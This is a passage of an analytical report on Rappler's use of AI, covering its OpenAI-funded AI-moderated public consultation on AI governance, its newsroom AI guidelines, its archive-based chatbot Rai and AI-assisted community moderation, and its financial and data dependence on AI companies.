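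*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested this preference in an experiment with a much larger sample of 1,850 adults in Germany. The survey took place in February 2025 and used quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, drawn at random from 12 that included summarising content, checking facts and translating. The descriptions randomly assigned three tasks to AI and three to humans. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also answered five questions about its quality, including whether they trusted the process and whether people like them would struggle to be heard.

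Respondents were less willing to join AI-run discussions and rated their quality lower. Because tasks were assigned to AI at random, the difference in ratings can be attributed to the AI itself. The gap was narrower among people who thought AI benefits society and wider among those who worried about its risks.

The German experiment measured reactions to the idea of an AI moderator, since nobody in it deliberated, whereas Rappler's participants had used one. It is useful that the two agree. The German result also exposes a problem with the main argument for AI moderation, which is that software can run any number of sessions at once. An AI moderator may put off people who distrust AI, and a consultation about AI badly needs their views.

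Whisper's transcription errors excluded people in a different way. Some errors in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, three major Philippine languages, significantly changed the meaning of what participants said. A summary of a faulty transcript reads as smoothly as a summary of a good one, so a mistake can end up in a policy idea unless someone checks the recording. The errors also affected the spoken discussions, which Rappler had added partly for people who struggle with technology. Whisper was 2023 software, but the obvious safeguard, having a speaker of the language check the transcript, was available then too.

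Rappler found the language model weak at writing enforceable rules and concluded that human experts had to be part of the process. Another grantee's process already included them. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn points of consensus into policy clauses, which experts and the public refined before a final vote. OpenAI reported that when Americans took part in this process, every resulting guideline had over 72 per cent support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. Rappler reported no vote in its articles, so its 95 ideas are best read as suggestions that came up in a session.

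Rappler's last warning, drawn from its work on propaganda, is that online mobs and disinformation networks could take over a consultation as they have taken over civic spaces before. "Mutya Bautista", the fictional analyst with more than a hundred Facebook groups, could have registered for aiDialogue too, unless someone checked who she was. Small private groups limit the damage one fake participant can do, but they don't address Rappler's subtler concern that a survey of real people may only measure how well propaganda has worked on them. This concern is serious, but taken to its limit it would discredit any consultation, and elections too. Organisers could also use it as an easy excuse to discount answers they dislike.

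### Who took part and who asked the questions

Fifteen small group sessions are a reasonable way to find out what people raise when asked about AI. They can't establish what Filipinos in general want, because some participants were self-selected and Rappler didn't report how the rest compared with the population. Four months earlier, the Collective Intelligence Project, an OpenAI partner, had 1,000 demographically representative Americans submit and rank statements about making AI safe, as its *AI Risk Prioritization* describes. That exercise could give some indication of national priorities, though participants had less room to explain themselves than they would in a conversation.

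Rappler's articles don't mention a control group either. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a separate deliberation on AI in which around 1,000 people answered surveys before and after but took no part in the discussions. Comparing them with the participants helps separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news. This matters because many of OpenAI's grantees found that public opinion on AI changed from day to day. Participants in that deliberation also received background materials and asked experts questions. Something similar could have helped Rappler, since the Demo Day notes list knowledge of AI among its challenges.

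A more awkward feature of the design is that the funder's own product, ChatGPT, ran the discussion. Participants answered ChatGPT's questions about what rules should apply to systems like it, and ChatGPT then summarised their answers and drafted the proposals. Nothing Rappler reported suggests that this softened the ideas. But any moderator influences a discussion by following up some answers and leaving others out of the summary, and here the same model handled both the follow-up questions and the summary. At Demo Day, according to the notes, another team was asked whether a different AI model would have produced substantially different results. Rappler could test this by giving the same transcripts to another company's model and to a human drafter, then comparing the three sets of ideas.

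OpenAI also had some influence over the subject. Jane Suiter, a political scientist who helped design Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, told Democracy Technologies that she worried about "who's setting the agenda" in online deliberations on AI. OpenAI suggested eight questions in its call, all about what models should do or say and none about whether a company should release a system. Teams could write their own, however, and Rappler's broader question about how AI should be governed allowed answers about whether to release a system.

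### What OpenAI took up

In its January 2024 list of lessons from the programme, OpenAI mentions Rappler once, crediting the team with finding that speech recognition tools like Whisper worked unevenly across languages, which made Philippine languages hard to transcribe. This was useful criticism of OpenAI's own product, but it was unrelated to the rules participants proposed.

The company also announced a Collective Alignment team to build a system for collecting the public's views on model behaviour and encoding them in its models. The team would run pilots with the grantees' prototypes. In April 2024 Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, said that this work had begun. OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024) records his prepared remarks, in which he described five of the ten projects but not Rappler's. The omission means little, since he didn't say which prototypes the team was using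 and brought up one of the five because a member of that project was on the call. OpenAI was still hosting events on the subject the following year. OpenAI's *Democratizing AI* (2025) is a recording of one about a contest called the Global Dialogues Challenge.

The January list and Lee's remarks don't connect any Rappler policy idea to a rule for an OpenAI model. Hapal has said that Rappler had many conversations with the company during the project but that "in the end nothing concrete has come out". He was answering a question in DW Akademie's *Advancing dialogue with the help of AI* about whether big technology companies were interested in Rappler as a partner, so he may not have had the policy ideas in mind. A resemblance between an idea and a rule wouldn't prove a link, because many people want human oversight of AI and a rule requiring it could have come from any of them. Proving one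 would require OpenAI to publish which inputs it used.

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, has disclosed such a link. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), the company had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for an AI system, and it used one of the resulting clauses to train a model that it deployed. The paper also proposes a scale, from 0 to 5, of how much power an organisation gives to a democratic process. At level 1, the public makes recommendations and the organisation interprets them as it wishes. At level 2, the public's decision must be specific enough to implement as written, and it takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance.

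Rappler's consultation belongs at level 1. Its ideas were too loosely drafted for level 2, and OpenAI would have been wrong to treat them as binding because the participants were self-selected and some transcripts were garbled. Aviv Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving more power to a process with such weaknesses. Ovadya was one of the programme's advisers and a co-author of the Konya team's paper.

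Hapal told DW Akademie that local governments also used the tool to consult their constituents and then drew up local policies, and that Rappler has made money from AI-powered market research. He did not name the policies, and he has an interest in promoting a service that Rappler sells.

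## Rappler's AI guidelines and its chatbot

In 2023, while it was asking the public how AI should be governed, Rappler published AI rules for its own staff. The rules cover both the tools Rappler builds and the tools it buys. Mendoza has since worked with Rappler's engineers on a chatbot that answers readers' questions from the Rappler archive.

### What the guidelines require

Staff may use generative AI to summarise, transcribe, translate, sort data, and check grammar and style, as long as a person oversees the work. They may not use it to make decisions or to replace employees or newsgathering, which Rappler says includes research, interviews and corroboration. Senior editors must vet AI images. Before a tool goes into general use, a small group of employees must test it and senior management must approve it.

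Rappler's guidelines require thorough human review of any text, video or audio made with AI before publication, and readers must be told that AI produced it. Mendoza repeated the disclosure rule at a conference in May 2024, saying "it needs to be clear and the public needs to know", according to PCIJ (2024). She also wanted management and staff to discuss a newsroom's policy together.

Rappler accepts responsibility for the accuracy and fairness of what it publishes, so it can't blame the software for a mistake. However, its guidelines don't specify which editor is accountable for a mistake, and they say only that violations will be "dealt with accordingly".

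Rappler seems to apply its guidelines more loosely than they are written. It puts AI-generated summaries on its articles with a notice that they "may have errors". The notice, which also appears on the page with the guidelines, satisfies the disclosure rule, but it raises doubt about whether editors thoroughly review the summaries, as the guidelines require.

Rappler calls the guidelines a work in progress and promises to post changes on the same page, which carries no notice of a revision. The page also doesn't mention chatbots, which is a gap because editors can't review answers generated in real time before readers see them. People have to check the stories the chatbot uses beforehand or correct its answers afterward.

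Rappler (2026) describes itself as the first organisation in the Philippines to publish its own AI guidelines. Castor (2023), in *PH’s first journalism AI guidelines to launch this week*, instead called a joint framework the first. About 20 journalists from many newsrooms drafted it at an Internews workshop on 26 and 27 September 2023. Castor also reported that the framework drew on existing Philippine policies, so at least one newsroom already had its own. That newsroom may have been Rappler, since the web address of the image illustrating its guidelines is dated September 2023, but this is weak evidence. Rappler's claim is plausible if it means the first single newsroom to publish its own rules. PIDS found that only a limited number of Philippine media organisations have formal AI policies.

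### From question to answer

The chatbot, Rai, grew out of work that Rappler did before ChatGPT existed. For the 2022 election, Rappler built a knowledge graph, a database of people, places and organisations and the relationships between them, such as a candidate's link to a party or a city's to its province. Graphwise, which supplied the database software, reports in its case study *Powering Transparent Fact-Based Journalism At Scale* that the team produced 46,165 candidate profiles using the graph, Rappler's own text generator and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Mendoza told PCIJ that the team had restricted the model to data they had verified, to reduce the chance of "weird stuff".

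The same restriction applies to conversations with Rai, Rappler's chatbot. Rai appeared on Rappler's app in October 2024, according to GIJN's *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting*, though Rappler has also given the year as 2023, when it introduced a focus group moderator also called Rai. The chatbot draws on more than 400,000 stories and on vetted datasets. Mendoza told GIJN that its sources include over 350,000 Rappler articles, ten years of Newsbreak's in-depth reporting, and candidates, results and voter rolls from the past five elections.

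One question she suggested asking Rai is "What were the concerns about the health insurance funds?" A general chatbot might answer it from its training or from any website. Rai uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a chosen collection, then gives them to a language model with the question. GraphRAG is a version that also searches a knowledge graph.

The system must first identify what the reader means, in this case presumably the funds of PhilHealth, the state health insurer. An ordinary text search would look for stories with similar wording, while a graph can also lead from the insurer to the officials who run it, and from them to stories that never mention health insurance. Rappler passes the model only the passages it needs. The model turns them into a conversational answer, which the app shows with links to several stories so the reader can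 check it.

Rai should reply that it doesn't know if it lacks vetted data or can't interpret the question confidently. Rappler began with politics, the subject Mendoza thinks it knows best. Rappler warns in its FAQ that foreign news usually comes from a Philippine perspective. Readers can ask questions in other languages, including Cebuano and Japanese.

Engineers can replace the chatbot's language model with another company's without rebuilding the archive or the graph, because the facts are in Rappler's store.

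### What can still go wrong

Limiting Rai to edited stories keeps out the propaganda pages that a web search might pick up. The model is also less likely to make things up because it has a passage to work from, and readers can catch errors more easily because they have the links. But the model can still misread a passage or conflate two stories. Experts told GIJN that this kind of barrier greatly reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it.

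Rai can also give a wrong answer by relying on a story that was correct when published but is now out of date. If Congress restores the money it cut from the insurer's budget, for example, Rai needs the later report to answer correctly. New stories are supposed to enter the system every 15 minutes, but in July 2025 a fault kept the latest ones out for several weeks.

Wrong links in the graph are harder for a reader to spot. Philippine political families pass down names as well as offices, so "Ferdinand Marcos" could be the president who was ousted in 1986 or the one elected in 2022. If the graph links a story to the wrong man, the chatbot's answer may be false even if it is fluent and comes with sources.

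The archive is also slanted. Latanya Sweeney, who heads Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab, told GIJN that newsworthy controversies could skew a chatbot's answers about a part of government. For example, a newsroom that investigates the health insurer will probably have many more stories about missing money than about claims paid on time.

Rappler's own reporters use Rai. Mendoza said the faith reporter uses it to help prepare background articles after doing his own groundwork. If he missed a mistake in its output and published it, Rai could later retrieve the mistake as a vetted fact.

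Neither the FAQ nor Mendoza's comments to GIJN include an accuracy rate or a number of users. The closest thing to a usage figure is Hapal's remark to DW Akademie that acceptance "seems to be OK". La Silla Vacía, a Colombian news site with a similar chatbot, keeps a fixed list of questions and expected answers. Its staff rerun the list whenever they change the model or its instructions, according to GIJN's *What We Learned Building a Chatbot for La Silla Vacía’s Newsroom Archive* (2026). Readers would learn much more from the published results of a test like this than from a general warning about errors. For now, Rappler asks readers to report mistakes by email and promises to correct the source material if needed. These corrections help people who ask later but don't reach those who have already read the wrong answer and left.

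### Moderating the community app

Rai is part of Rappler Communities, an app launched in December 2023 to give readers a place to talk outside social media. Rappler's house rules prohibit personal attacks and swearing, and its community guidelines ban hate speech and calls to violence. Hapal told DW Akademie that AI checks for violations around the clock and flags them, and a human moderator then decides what to do. The moderators are Rappler staff, including journalists.

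An early 2024 newsletter from Rappler describes a harsher procedure, in which a bot automatically censored harmful messages and users could appeal to human moderators. Rappler may have changed the system since, or it may block the most obvious abuse and flag the rest. Under Hapal's version, a post that the software misjudges stays up until a person has looked at it, whereas the earlier procedure removes it and leaves the author to appeal. A reader who quotes one of Duterte's speeches could easily break the rule on swearing without insulting anybody, and a person is more likely than a filter to recognize that.

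Neither account covers how often the AI flags harmless posts or misses abusive ones. Each chat room had only 200 to 300 members in early 2024, few enough for staff to check flagged posts themselves. With a much larger community, staff would be tempted to let the software decide.

### Why Mendoza wants newsrooms to build

Mendoza's main reason for building Rai is to reach readers directly. She told GIJN that social media had "really deprioritized news" and that newsletters were not much of a habit in the Philippines. Rai gives people a reason to download the app. She also objects that general chatbots treat information from all sources as equally reliable, whereas Rappler stands by its stories.

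She said a newsroom can buy a summarising tool and plug it in, but a conversational chatbot needs guardrails that journalists have to help design. On AI-FLUENT, she discussed how Rappler chooses between building its own tools and using existing ones. The weeks-long update failure shows why small teams might hesitate. Rappler's chief data officer has advised smaller newsrooms to start with manageable projects and find partners at universities, according to Kiripost's *Smaller Newsrooms Can Adopt AI Through Partnerships, Rappler Data Chief Says*.

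Her fullest argument is in a Rappler newsletter that MEXC reposted. Mendoza (2025), in *[Inside the Newsroom] Confronting journalism’s Oppenheimer moment*, answered two predictions published by Nieman Lab, which covers journalism and technology. One was that explainers were dead because people now got them from AI, so newsrooms should focus on scoops, investigations and other work that AI can't or won't summarise. The other was "agentic journalism", in which reporters would supply facts, quotes and context to AI systems that assemble them for each user.

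Mendoza thought both were partly right, but she rejected the idea that original reporting was safe. A student journalist in Rappler's fellowship programme had spent months investigating a political dynasty in the Bicol region that paid around a million pesos for social media ads attacking its rivals. ChatGPT instantly produced detailed findings from the story. Rappler had restricted AI crawlers in its robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away from parts of a site. She wrote that ChatGPT still used Rappler's content, sometimes through other sites that had copied it.

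She concluded from the speed of the answer that ChatGPT already had the whole article in its database, but a chatbot can also look up an article quickly in a search index. Her stronger evidence is that Rappler had observed AI bots harvesting its site. The German broadcaster DW found in its own tests that standard tools such as robots.txt were failing to protect its journalism. When it tried letting the bots in, its infrastructure bills rose by about 20 per cent.

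Her deeper complaint about agentic journalism is that reporters would be harvesting information for machines, and she asked what would then become of journalism's "soul and its mission". Some outlets have since gone further than the prediction. Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (2026) describes five outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI agents to report, edit and publish. Rappler's guidelines would rule this out because they don't allow AI output to replace newsgathering.

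Mendoza proposes instead that newsrooms own their connection to readers and work together. Six Southeast Asian newsrooms met at Rappler's headquarters the month before her newsletter, according to Malaysiakini's *Asean newsrooms band together* (2025). In May 2026, Rappler and 12 other news organisations signed a statement against "parasitic AI scrapers", which MindaNews published as *Manifesto for World Press Freedom Day* (2026).

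### Dependence on AI companies

Ressa said in GIJN's *How Rappler Is Building Its Own Communities to Counter AI* that Rappler had a large language model of its own, but the FAQ describes Rai as relying on existing models for its language. Rappler says Rai can use several models, including OpenAI's, so it may be paying the kind of company that Mendoza accuses of taking Rappler's work.

Rappler replies that it can switch suppliers. This protects it if one supplier raises its prices or withdraws its service, but moving to another large company leaves Rappler just as dependent on the industry. Switching also takes work. La Silla Vacía learned in 2023 that a prompt that worked in April could fail in May because the model had changed without warning, even though the newsroom hadn't switched.

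Rappler adds that it protects its data by passing on only the passages needed for each answer. No company receives the whole archive at once, but over thousands of questions those passages could add up to a good part of it. The company's contract determines what it may do with them, and the FAQ doesn't give the terms. In an essay for Rappler, Ressa criticised newsrooms for "giving these companies our data and relationships". She said Bloomberg's alternative of training an open-source model on its own data was expensive, and that Rappler had done what it could afford.

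Rappler also has financial ties to technology companies. OpenAI paid for the 2023 consultation, and a programme supported by Google is backing Rappler's next AI product. In Nieman Reports' *Are You Going to Contribute to the Chaos?* (2024), Rappler's executive editor, Glenda Gloria, called its relationship with Facebook, a fact-checking partner, "a frenemy situation", but saw no reason to refuse Facebook's grants. Rappler's conduct since then supports her view. Mendoza attacked OpenAI two years after its grant, and Rappler signed the May 2026 statement criticising Google by name less than three months after announcing the Google-supported award. However, outsiders can't see which stories a newsroom decides not to pursue.

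### Keeping the readers

AI answers threaten Rappler's traffic, 50 to 60 per cent of which came from search by Ressa's account in 2024. She cited an estimate that news sites would lose at least another 30 per cent of their traffic to AI search. Rai could have a similar effect on individual stories, because a reader who gets a good answer may not open the articles behind it. Mendoza complains that people ignore the links in AI answers, and Rai's users may well do the same. But they are still in Rappler's app, where Rappler can invite them to join a discussion or become paying members.

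That only works if people use the app. Hapal reports in *Why readers leave (and what we're building about it)* that about 15 per cent of sessions on Rappler involve more than one page. Most of its audience sees only an article page and so never encounters Rai. Rappler also surveyed 336 site visitors and 100 registered users and subscribers. About two-thirds said they often or almost always needed more context for complex stories, and over half said they left to search elsewhere when they didn't get it. These findings support Mendoza's view that readers want what the archive contains, but suggest that a separate app was an awkward place to offer it. The Google-backed Intelligent Reader Assistant is meant to put explanations on the article page without the reader having to ask.

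Blocking AI crawlers also has a drawback. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compared changes in traffic at publishers that blocked AI bots with changes at those that didn't, and found that blocking reduced traffic to large publishers' sites. Mendoza calls the traffic that AI systems send "downright pitiful", but these systems may also help people discover a news site that they later visit directly. Rappler could therefore lose readers if it blocks the bots, although letting them in could mean losing control of its reporting.

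Payment would ease the problem, and Mendoza wrote that Rappler had asked for it. OpenAI had paid a few publishers, none of them in the Global South. The PIDS researchers suggest exploring policies that would compensate news organisations when AI companies use their work, which could give Rappler bargaining power it lacks on its own.
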